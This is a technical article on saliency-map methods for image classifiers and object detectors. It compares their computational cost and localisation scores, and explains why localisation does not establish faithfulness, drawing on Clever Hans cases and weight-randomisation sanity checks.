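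SmoothGrad was the fastest method in that test, which is hard to explain. It computes many gradients for each map, so it should never be faster than a single gradient, which took 31.9 milliseconds. Batching could remove most of the extra time but couldn't make SmoothGrad faster than one gradient. VarGrad needs the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad, yet took nearly twice as long. The preprint doesn't give the GPU model, the batch size or the number of samples, so the cause is unclear. The single gradient may have run first, so that its time includes one-off setup. The timer may also have stopped before the GPU finished, because a program continues running after it sends work to a GPU.

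RISE is also surprisingly fast in the preprint. It takes 670 milliseconds, about 20 times faster than in the test by Fel and colleagues, while the gradient takes almost the same time in both. With 8,000 masks, that would mean 12,000 passes a second, averaged over networks that include large transformers. It seems more likely that the preprint used far fewer masks. If so, its RISE maps are also noisier, and its accuracy and time for RISE are for a version that needs less computation than the one in the earlier tables.

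To get a usable timing, the tester should run each method a few times before starting the clock, wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, and report the median and the slowest runs as well as the mean. The report should also give the hardware, batch size, peak memory and number of passes. A reader can at least use the number of passes to check whether the time is plausible.

### Which methods no other method beats

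A tester who has an accuracy score and a running time for each method can plot one against the other. A method is dominated if another is at least as accurate and at least as fast, and better on at least one of the two. The methods that are not dominated form the frontier. A user who cares only about accuracy and speed has no reason to choose a method off the frontier.

The next table gives the times from *Does Explainability Transfer?* and the mean of its published scores over the eight networks. Bold marks the methods on the frontier for each score. GradientSHAP is a randomised method related to Integrated Gradients. The table omits the two attention-based methods because they were run on only one network.

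| Method | Time (ms) | Mean pointing score | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | **0.874** | **0.420** |
| Input×Gradient | 22.1 | 0.706 | 0.374 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.0 | 0.768 | **0.424** |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | **0.875** | **0.486** |
| Gradient | 31.9 | 0.714 | 0.363 |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 | 0.785 | – |
| VarGrad | 40.4 | 0.841 | **0.500** |
| Integrated Gradients | 479.6 | 0.773 | – |
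| RISE | 669.9 | 0.776 | – |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | 0.866 | – |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 0.836 | – |

Only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are on the frontier for the pointing game. Their scores are effectively tied, since the averages differ by 0.001 and the published scores have only two decimals. For every slow method, a faster one scores at least as high. Occlusion, for example, takes about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad and scores lower.

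This frontier depends on the suspicious SmoothGrad timing. If SmoothGrad took longer than Grad-CAM, as the pass counts suggest, it would drop off the frontier, and Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM++ would replace it as slightly faster but much less accurate options. A saving of 2 to 4 milliseconds is too small to decide the choice between them. Methods whose times differ by less than the timing uncertainty should count as equally fast.

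VarGrad joins the frontier when accuracy is measured by the energy score, because it has the highest average of the six methods with an energy score. It scores 0.014 higher than Grad-CAM and takes about 14 milliseconds longer. RISE, LIME and occlusion have no energy scores, so one of them might also join the frontier if it were scored. The preprint's plot shows pointing scores, which support a conclusion about localisation on these networks. They don't measure how faithfully the slow maps reflect the model, so the plot doesn't support its caption, "Cost buys no fidelity".

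Averaging over networks also hides differences that matter to someone using only one network. On EfficientViT-B1, occlusion has the highest pointing score, 0.96 compared with 0.92 for SmoothGrad, so it is on the frontier despite taking 11 seconds. On EfficientViT-B2, SmoothGrad is the fastest method and ties for the most accurate, so it dominates every other method.

The frontier should include only methods the user can run, because a method that others beat on both speed and accuracy in the full comparison can still be the best one available. A user without access to gradients can choose from RISE, LIME and occlusion in the table. Of these, LIME is on the frontier with 0.866, RISE is on it because it takes less than half as long, and occlusion is not on it.

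### Trading time for noise

RISE, LIME and SmoothGrad appear as single points in a plot of localisation accuracy against speed, but changing the number of samples moves each method along a curve. Using more samples takes longer and gives a less noisy map.

In RISE, the saliency of a pixel is an average over $N$ random masks. If a single mask's contribution to pixel $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standard error of the average is

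$$\mathrm{SE}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt N}$$

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many passes. Suppose the true saliency is 0.52 on the dog's head and 0.50 on the cup, with $\sigma_i=0.5$ for both. With 500 masks the standard error is 0.022, larger than the difference, so the peak could easily land on the cup. With 8,000 masks it is 0.0056, and the peak will usually land on the head. If the head's true saliency were 0.70, even 500 masks would be enough.

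The number of samples needed depends on the photograph and on what the user wants from the map. A clear peak settles early, while ranking the weaker regions may take thousands more passes. A simple check is to split the masks in half, make a map from each half, and compare the two maps. If their peaks are on different objects, the full map needs more samples. The full map is less noisy than either half, so this check slightly overstates its noise.

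Integrated Gradients behaves differently because its steps are at fixed points, so its error comes from approximating an integral by a sum rather than from chance. Because the method has the completeness property, a tester can increase the number of steps until the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Checking the total takes almost no extra computation, and it lets the tester stop at 20 steps for an easy image and continue to 300 for a hard one. Even when the total matches, the values of individual pixels may not have settled, because errors at different pixels can cancel.

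### Sobol attribution

Fel and colleagues tried to get more information out of each pass. Like RISE, their method covers many parts of the image at once, but each cell of an 11-by-11 grid can be dimmed by any amount instead of being switched on or off. The method then asks how much of the variation in the "dog" score is due to a given cell. If $X_i$ is the brightness of cell $i$ and $X_{\sim i}$ the brightness of all the others, the total Sobol index of the cell is

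$$S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other cell is held fixed. It includes the effects cell $i$ has on its own and those it has only in combination with other cells.

The two-input model from the start, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, shows the difference. If both signals vary evenly between 0 and 1, the ear alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance, the muzzle alone for another 3/7, and the combination for the last 1/7. The total index counts the combination towards both signals, so each gets 4/7. The totals add up to more than 1, so they can't be read as shares of the score.

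To estimate the index, the method draws $N$ pairs of masks, $A_j$ and $B_j$. For each cell it makes a third mask, $C_j^{(i)}$, which is $A_j$ with the value of cell $i$ taken from $B_j$. The two scores $f(A_j)$ and $f(C_j^{(i)})$ can then differ only because of that cell:

$$\hat S_{T_i}=\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(f(A_j)-f\big(C_j^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores, and the 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. The method needs $N$ passes for the first masks, $N$ for the second and $N$ for each of the $d$ cells, which makes $N(d+2)$ in total. With $N=32$ and 121 cells, that is 3,936 passes. Doubling the number of cells along each side of the grid roughly quadruples the total.

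Sobol attribution takes its masks from a sequence that spreads points evenly instead of at random, which usually makes averages settle faster. Fel and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs with EfficientNet, a small convolutional network. They compared each method's maps after fewer passes with its own map after 10,000. With 1,000 passes, the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol attribution and 0.65 for RISE. With 7,000, it was 0.97 for Sobol attribution and 0.73 for RISE.

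The RISE figures show that 10,000 passes aren't enough to produce a stable ranking of all the pixels. A RISE map made with 7,000 masks still agrees only moderately with the final map, so the final map must be noisy too. The test also measures only a method's self-consistency, so a method that always highlighted the image centre would score a perfect 1 after a single pass.

The next table gives the pointing scores for ResNet50 with the times from the same test. Fong and colleagues published the scores for the other methods.

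| Method | Needs only outputs | Time (s) | VOC07 (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | 0.015 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | no | 0.040 | 90.7 | 58.5 |
| Sobol attribution | yes | 6.38 | 89.6 | 57.3 |
| Sobol attribution, signed | yes | 6.72 | 86.7 | 57.5 |
| RISE | yes | 13.19 | 86.4 | 54.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | no | 26.48 | 88.9 | 56.5 |

Grad-CAM and contrastive Excitation Backprop are the only methods on the frontier. Among the black-box methods, Sobol attribution is more accurate than RISE on both sets and takes half the time. Because variance has no direction, a cup that lowers the "dog" score can count as much as a muzzle that raises it. The signed version corrects for this by multiplying each index by the sign of the change in score when the cell is covered. It scores 0.2 points higher than the unsigned version on COCO but 2.9 points lower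 on VOC07. On VGG16, for which Fel and colleagues give no times, the signed version has the highest score of any method on both sets (89.8% on VOC07 and 55.2% on COCO), so a slow black-box method may still be worth using on some networks.

The comparison changes again under the deletion score, another measure of accuracy, which a later section covers. It measures how fast the model's output falls as pixels are removed in the order the map ranks them, and lower is better. On ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet50, Sobol attribution scored 0.121, RISE 0.127, Grad-CAM 0.141 and random removal 0.235, so Grad-CAM no longer dominates the two slow methods. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.123, and it beat Sobol attribution on the other three networks, using at most a few hundred passes. The main reason to use Sobol attribution is therefore that it works on models whose gradients are unavailable.

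Fel and colleagues also report a deletion score of 0.151 on ResNet50V2 with 492 passes, an eighth of the usual number. This keeps about three quarters of the full run's improvement over random removal. They call the score competitive, but it is worse than the scores for Grad-CAM and for RISE with 8,000 masks, so the shorter run is best suited to a first look.

More passes through the model don't always produce a better map. On film reviews, plain occlusion, which leaves out one word at a time, had the best deletion scores of the seven methods tested, ahead of both forms of Sobol attribution. The standard masks for Sobol attribution removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the result. When Fel and colleagues made the masks remove far fewer words, Sobol attribution caught up. On photographs, however, occlusion did worse than random removal on all four networks.

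### Dividing accuracy by cost

*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* combines accuracy and computation into one number for saliency methods that explain object detectors. It starts from a greedy search, which divides the photograph into regions and reveals them one by one. At each step, the search tries every remaining region and keeps the one that helps the detector most. With $m$ regions, this takes $m(m+1)/2$ trials. The published counts are consistent with two passes per trial, one with the chosen regions visible and one with them removed, so 100 regions take 10,100 passes and 50 regions take about a quarter as many.

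PhaseWin, the faster search, tests every remaining region only at the start of each phase. It adds the best one, discards the regions that helped much less, and searches a small group of promising regions for the next additions. When the gains drop sharply, it may end the phase and start a new one. The table shows results for correct detections on COCO by Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions of what to find. The insertion score measures how fast the detector's output recovers as regions reappear, and higher is better. D-RISE is RISE adapted to detectors, and D-HSIC is another black-box method.

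| Method | Passes | Insertion | Pointing | Energy | Accuracy–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.184 | 8.92 |
| D-HSIC | 1,536 | 0.378 | 0.733 | 0.186 | 2.46 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.984 | 0.205 | 2.04 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.989 | 0.163 | 1.81 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.950 | 0.185 | 0.88 |
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.989 | 0.205 | 0.54 |

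With 50 regions, PhaseWin keeps 92% of the greedy search's insertion score with 21% of the passes. The headline claim of over 95% with about 20% of the passes slightly overstates the result on this dataset. Both searches choose regions to make the insertion curve rise quickly, which gives them an advantage on this score over D-RISE and D-HSIC.

The last column is the insertion score divided by the number of passes, times a constant:

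$$\text{ratio}=\frac{k\cdot\text{accuracy}}{\text{passes}}$$

The paper gives the constant as 1,000, but its printed values fit 10,000. This doesn't affect the order of the methods, but it would mislead anyone who used 1,000 to compute the ratio for a new method and compared the result with the table.

A more serious problem is that the ratio favours methods that need few passes, almost regardless of quality. D-HSIC has a better ratio than the greedy search with 50 regions, although its insertion score is much lower and it misses the object in over a quarter of cases. The paper leaves the ratio blank for Grad-CAM, but an insertion score of 0.244 and roughly two passes would give about 1,200. That is over 130 times PhaseWin's ratio, although Grad-CAM has half PhaseWin's insertion score and a pointing score of only 17%. A random map needs no passes, so its ratio would be infinite.

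Using the ratio also assumes that zero is the natural floor for accuracy and that twice the accuracy is worth exactly twice the running time. Few users have such preferences. A live display has a hard time limit and gains nothing from being faster than that, while an auditor may accept 20 times the running time for the last 8% of accuracy. The paper suggests using the ratio only above some minimum quality. Once there is a minimum, though, it is simpler to pick the fastest method that meets it, or to set a time limit and pick the most accurate method within it.

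The frontier shows, as the ratio does not, that the older greedy search with 50 regions has a better insertion score than PhaseWin with 100 and needs fewer passes. The same is true on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes. By energy score, D-HSIC joins the frontier, but only among the methods in the table. ODAM, a gradient method for detectors, should need only a few passes, and its energy score of 0.203 is almost as good as the greedy search's. Including it would push D-HSIC and PhaseWin off the energy frontier, although its pointing score is only 54%.

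PhaseWin's savings also depend on the model. They rely on diminishing returns, where a region that adds little now will add even less later and can safely be dropped. If the detector needs several regions together, a region that looks useless at first may become important once the others are visible. This seems to be usual for Florence-2, another model that can locate objects. On COCO, PhaseWin needed 2,184 passes for Florence-2, only 14% fewer than the 2,548 needed for the greedy search.

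### Paying once for a trained explainer

Another way to save time is to train a second network to produce the maps. Training is slow, but each map then takes about one forward pass of that network. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) did this in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. According to Fong and colleagues, the second network learns to predict the kind of mask that earlier methods found by searching separately for each image. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates from many forward passes. The training uses the model's scores on masked inputs, so it doesn't require precomputed Shapley values.

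Whether training pays off depends on the number of maps. If training takes $T$ seconds, the old method $t_1$ seconds per map and the explainer $t_2$, the explainer saves time after

$$n^*=\frac{T}{t_1-t_2}$$

maps. Suppose training takes ten hours and the explainer then needs 0.02 seconds per map. Compared with RISE at 13.19 seconds, it pays off after about 2,700 maps. Compared with Grad-CAM at 0.015 seconds, it never does.

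A trained explainer has learned the behaviour of one particular model, so the calculation starts again whenever the model changes. The explainer can also make a new kind of mistake. If almost every training photograph of a dog came with a map highlighting the dog, the explainer may highlight the dog even in a photograph where the model relied on a cup. The fast map would look right and score a hit. A sensible precaution is to compare the fast maps with the slow method's maps on a random sample of new images and on any unusual ones.

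Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, avoid both the training and the backward pass. They compute simple statistics of the activations at several depths during the forward pass and combine them into one map. The map is detailed and takes little compute, but on its own it doesn't depend on the class. To explain "dog" rather than "cup", it has to be combined with a method such as Grad-CAM, which requires part of a backward pass.

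### Four choices

An auditor explaining one disputed decision can almost ignore speed. Five RISE runs with different random masks would take just over a minute on the GPU that Fel and colleagues used, and one extremal perturbation run would take less than half a minute. The auditor should spend the time on repeats and on methods that work in different ways, such as Integrated Gradients with several baselines and a method that covers parts of the image. If the methods disagree, the auditor should know before anyone relies on a map. A slightly higher localisation score is a poor reason to choose one method, since the auditor wants to know what the model used.

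A live display of video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds per frame, including the model's own prediction. Frames arrive one at a time, so batching over images doesn't help. Grad-CAM is the natural first choice on a convolutional network, because its 15 milliseconds include a forward pass that the display needs anyway. Contrastive Excitation Backprop takes 40 milliseconds, which would use up the whole allowance. The slowest frames matter more than the average because they make the picture stutter. On a network where Grad-CAM localises badly, such as the EfficientViT models, SmoothGrad with a handful of samples is worth trying, but the developer should time it on the actual device. The developer could also update the map only every fifth frame, which allows 200 milliseconds.

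At the times Fel and colleagues measured, explaining a million images on one GPU would take about 4 hours with Grad-CAM, 11 hours with contrastive Excitation Backprop, 74 days with Sobol attribution, 153 days with RISE and 306 days with extremal perturbations. Batching different photographs together should make the first two faster, since both ran well below the GPU's capacity. If only a slow method will do, a trained explainer becomes attractive. Often, though, a sample is enough. To estimate how often the map peaks on the cup, 10,000 random photographs give a standard error of at most half a percentage point, and RISE could process them in a day and a half. A million full-size maps take about 200 gigabytes of storage at four bytes per pixel, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for Grad-CAM's original 7-by-7 grids.

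When a model can be reached only through someone else's server, each forward pass is a request, and the limit is the number of requests. If each request takes 50 milliseconds and they have to run one after another, RISE needs almost 7 minutes per map and Sobol attribution a little over 3. The ResNet50 evidence favours starting with Sobol attribution. With only a few hundred requests available, the choice is between a short Sobol run and occlusion with a coarse grid, where 14 by 14 positions take 197 requests. All these methods need a numerical score. If the server returns only a label such as "dog", most masked images will give the same answer, and learning anything about which parts mattered will take many more requests.

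## Why a high localisation score does not show that a map is faithful

The methods on the frontier in the previous section quickly produce maps that highlight the object. An auditor needs to know whether a map highlights what the model used to make its prediction, and a good localisation score is evidence of that only if the model used the object.

### From the object to the evidence

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 photographs of dogs, relying on the dog in 80 of them and on the background in the other 20. A perfectly faithful saliency method peaks on the dog in only those 80, so it scores 80% in the pointing game.

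Suppose someone runs an object detector, puts a bright spot in the middle of each dog's box, and presents the results as saliency maps for the classifier. These maps score 100%, although the detector has no connection to the classifier. They are wrong for the 20 photographs in which the classifier relied on the background, which are the ones where a user most needs a warning.

The example generalises. Let $a$ be the share of photographs in which the model relied on the object, and $s$ the pointing score. Call a map correct if its peak is on the object when the model used the object, and off it when the model used something else. The share $c$ of correct maps then has to satisfy

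$$|a+s-1|\;\le\;c\;\le\;1-|a-s|$$

For the detector, $a=0.8$ and $s=1$, so exactly 80% of its maps are correct. A perfectly faithful method would score 80%, but a method with that score can have anywhere from 60% to 100% of its maps correct. In the worst case, it points at the background in 20 photographs where the model used the dog, and at the dog in the 20 where the model used the background.

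A tester usually knows $s$ but not $a$. This definition of a correct map also ignores where on the object the peak falls, so if the model relied on the dog's ears and the map peaks on the tail, the map still counts as correct.

The difference between localisation and faithfulness matters most when people tune a method by its localisation score. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) observe in *Ablation Path Saliency* that several researchers seem to have used the pointing game to choose their settings. In the example above, a blur that moved 10 of the 20 background peaks onto the dog would raise a faithful method's score from 80% to 90%, but those 10 maps would now be wrong about what the model used.

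### Models that rely on something else

The 80 and 20 are invented, but researchers have found real models that behave this way, and often call them Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

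The best-known case in image classification also involves horses and comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, the same dataset the pointing game uses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. LRP maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

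Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs to check whether the maps were right. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone because they show directly that the tag affected the output.

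The paper gives no pointing score for the horse case, but we can estimate what a faithful method would get. A tag in the corner will usually lie well outside the horse's box, so a map that highlights it counts as a miss. If the classifier used the tag whenever it was present and the horse otherwise, a perfectly faithful method would score about 80% on horses. The true figure would probably be lower, because the classifier also used wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in the background.

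The problem would barely show in the overall score, because VOC07 has 20 equally weighted classes and a 20-point drop on horses lowers the class mean by only one point. A tester who saw that difference between two methods would probably attribute it to sampling error or conclude that the lower-scoring method was slightly worse.

Ships could have a larger effect, because the Fisher vector classifier recognised them mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture. A faithful method might therefore miss the ship in most trials.

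The deep network had a similar fault with aeroplanes. It accepts only square images, so the software pads other photographs to make them square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as evidence for the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. No marked region could contain this evidence, because the padding isn't part of the photograph. A tester who crops the map back to the original picture before scoring it would delete the evidence.

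LRP, the method behind these discoveries, had the lowest pointing score of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested on VOC07 with GoogLeNet. The discoveries were made with different networks and LRP settings, so this doesn't show that LRP is more faithful than its competitors. But someone who used that ranking to choose a method for finding faults in a classifier would have tried LRP last.

Zhang and colleagues also published maps that miss the object but may still be faithful. Their map for "sink" peaks on the tap, and their map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They call this false focus, and explain that the objects often appear together in photographs. If the network did learn to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was faithful and the fault was in what the network had learned. In another example, a classifier's map for "father" is mostly on the child. An annotator would draw the box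 around the man, but the network may well use the presence of a child to distinguish a father from any other man.

### Untrained networks that find objects

A map may land on the object for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) tested how well untrained convolutional networks with random weights located objects. For each photograph, they added up the feature maps of the last layer, kept the cells above the average, and turned these into a box, which they scored at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

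Saliency maps from a ResNet-50 with random weights located the object correctly in 48.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 51.9% for the trained network. The table also gives results for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and for two other set-ups. Its last row gives the score for a box around the whole photograph.

| Correct boxes (%), Cao and Wu | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random weights | CUB, trained | CUB, random weights |
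|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed activations, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Summed activations, ViT-Base | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Whole photograph | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

On ImageNet, the trained ResNet-50 scores 13.1 points higher than the whole-photograph box, and the untrained one scores 9.4 points higher. By this measure, the untrained network has 72% of the trained network's advantage on ImageNet and 88% on CUB.

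Cao and Wu suspect that this happens because backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects. They think ReLU is more likely to set smooth areas, such as sky or water, to zero after many layers, which lowers the sum of the activations on the background. Two experiments fit this explanation. Replacing ReLU with the arctan function lowered the untrained network's ImageNet score to 36.6%, and removing all but the first stage of layers lowered it to 41.3%. The effect also depends on the network's design. Untrained, Inception v3 scored 52.2%, but VGG-16 scored only 40.8%, barely above the whole-photograph box.

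These results don't hold for every saliency method on an untrained network. The summed activations are the same for "dog" and "cup", so they don't explain any particular class. CAM weights the feature maps by their connection to one class, and with random weights its ImageNet score falls from 52.9% to 33.8%, below the score for the whole photograph. Cao and Wu also didn't run the pointing game. Even the trained networks' ImageNet scores are only about as high as that of Choe and colleagues' centred blob under a similar rule.

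CAM and the summed activations score only one point apart on ImageNet when the network is trained. Without the learned weights, CAM loses 19 points and the summed activations lose fewer than 4. A tester who saw only the trained scores could not tell that CAM depends heavily on what the network learned and the summed activations hardly at all.

It would therefore be useful to run each saliency method on untrained copies of the network, using several sets of random weights, and report those scores as an extra baseline. A large gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores shows that the learned weights affect the localisation. It doesn't show that the map is faithful, because a trained network can still rely on the cup.

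### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already used untrained networks to test saliency methods directly. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights can't be showing what the network learned. Their tests compare one map with another, so they don't need marked regions.

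The first test randomises the model's weights in stages, from the output layer down towards the input. At each step the tester randomises one more block of layers, computes a new map for the same photograph, and compares it with the original. For Inception v3 this takes 17 steps, after which no learned weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others, which shows which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways, including rank correlation with and without the signs of the saliency values.

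The second test randomises the data. The tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The tester then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

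The table summarises their results. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | outline of the object stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
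| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still highlights the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change | – |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their sanity checks, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient are harder to judge. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

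The outline remains because both methods multiply the gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. So for a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, even random gradients give a map in the shape of the digit. Such a map would score well in a localisation test where the digit is the marked region, even though the network contributed only noise.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one 3-by-3 filter $w$, followed by ReLU and a sum over the whole picture. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for a pixel away from the border is

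$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby outputs are positive. In a plain area, these outputs are usually all positive or all zero, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At the edge of an object, some are positive and some aren't, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This also happens with a random filter. Adebayo and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like those of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model.

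The pointing game didn't expose this weakness. In Fong and colleagues' results for VOC07 with ResNet50, guided backpropagation beat both the plain gradient and the centre baseline. The tests used different networks, but Adebayo and colleagues found the same failure on every network they tried.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A method that produced fresh random noise for every model would also pass, because its maps would change completely each time.

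### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a good method should be sensitive to the model's weights. But they object to judging a method's quality by how much its maps change when the weights are randomised, and to rejecting methods on this test alone. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods on this test, but clearly better on one that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how the model's output changes.

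One of their explanations is that the test rewards noise. It often compares maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is computed patch by patch. If $A$ and $B$ are the maps before and after randomisation, one factor of the index is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. Two maps with a correlation of 0.5 get about 0.50. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance and get about 0.01, which is nearly a perfect result in this test. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may come from this and not from any sensitivity to what the network learned.

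Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. In the notation used earlier, $f=h\circ g$, where $g$ is the lower part of the network and $h$ the upper part. If $g$ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of $h$ can make the output depend on the grass. A faithful map should therefore give the grass a value of zero before and after $h$ is randomised, so the two maps stay somewhat similar. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave little importance to a lake and a lawn.

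Even the output of a ResNet may change little when one layer is randomised, because the network's skip connections carry activations past that layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. If the model still behaves much the same way, a faithful map should also look much the same.

They also review earlier criticism. Some of the original results used absolute values, and Integrated Gradients passes instead of failing if the signs are kept. Other researchers found that the same method can do well or badly depending on the network and the task.

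These objections are strong reasons not to rank methods by the test, but they don't fully defend guided backpropagation. The argument about grass relies on the lower layers keeping their learned weights, and no layer does in the last step of the test. Some similarity may still be legitimate then, since Cao and Wu's results suggest that even a random network responds more to textured objects than to plain backgrounds. But if a map is nearly identical for a trained and a fully random network, it can't show a user what training changed. At most, it might show something about the network's design. The blurring test doesn't settle whether a map is faithful either. On photographs where the model does rely on the object, blurring any part of that object may lower the output, so a method that is good at finding objects could do well whether or not its maps reflect the model.

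The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer and reports how far the correlation between maps falls as more layers are randomised. A low correlation is ambiguous in the same way as a low SSIM, because noise also produces it.

A few additions would make such a result easier to interpret:

- a map of pure noise as a control, to show the result a useless method would get
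- a comparison of maps for two nearly identical photographs on the trained network, since a method whose maps already differ there will appear sensitive to anything
- the change in the class scores at each step, so that the tester expects a large change in the map only when the model itself has changed
- results with and without signs, for methods whose signs have a meaning
- a full randomisation of the network, as well as the steps from the top down

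With these controls, the test works best for finding methods whose maps ignore the learned weights. It can't show which of the remaining methods is most faithful.

### The case for localisation scores

Zhang and colleagues, who invented the pointing game, wrote that it "purely compares the spatial selectiveness" of the maps, and they didn't present it as a test of faithfulness. It works well as a test of selectiveness, which matters because a map meant to explain one class is defective if it barely depends on the class. But a good result for selectiveness doesn't show that a map reflects the model's reasons.

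Sagemüller and Verdier give a more direct argument for caring about the score. Their method gradually replaces parts of a photograph with a neutral image, such as a blurred copy, and looks for the order that keeps the classifier's answer unchanged for as long as possible. They write that a pointing score shouldn't be the main criterion for judging a saliency method, and that the misses may be the most insightful cases because they could reveal that the classifier uses the background. But they think it reasonable to expect a useful method to score about as well as the best existing ones. They argue that if existing methods score highly, the classifier must base its decisions largely on the objects.

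The argument that high scores show the classifier uses objects is partly circular, because it assumes that the maps are faithful. A method that simply finds objects would get the same scores. The argument is stronger when very different methods agree. RISE, which uses only the model's outputs, scored 86.4% on VOC07 with ResNet50, not far below Grad-CAM. Its maps would probably not peak on the object that often if the classifier usually relied on something else. This supports the claim that the classifier uses objects but doesn't prove it.

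Their own method fell short of the expectation. On 1,000 VOC07 photographs with ResNet50, it scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Grad-CAM. On the difficult subset, it scored 64.8%, compared with 80.4%. They say the cause could be a limit of the method or remaining problems with its stability, but they also suggest that the extra misses might show that it is more sensitive to odd behaviour in the classifier. This is possible, but without further evidence anyone could excuse a poor score in the same way. To support this explanation, they would need to examine the misses and show that the highlighted background affected the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

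### When a low score is informative

A score below the centre baseline is a good reason to look for a technical fault. Sagemüller and Verdier found one this way when a version of their method scored 52.4% on a sample of 100 photographs from VOC07, while always pointing at the centre scored 71.4%. The smoothing they used to keep the masks natural was pushing the peaks towards the edges and corners. In one example, the mask kept enough of a dog's head for the classifier to recognise it, but its highest point was in front of the nose. Suppressing the map near the borders raised the score to 76.4%. The classifier had not changed, so most of the earlier misses came from the method.

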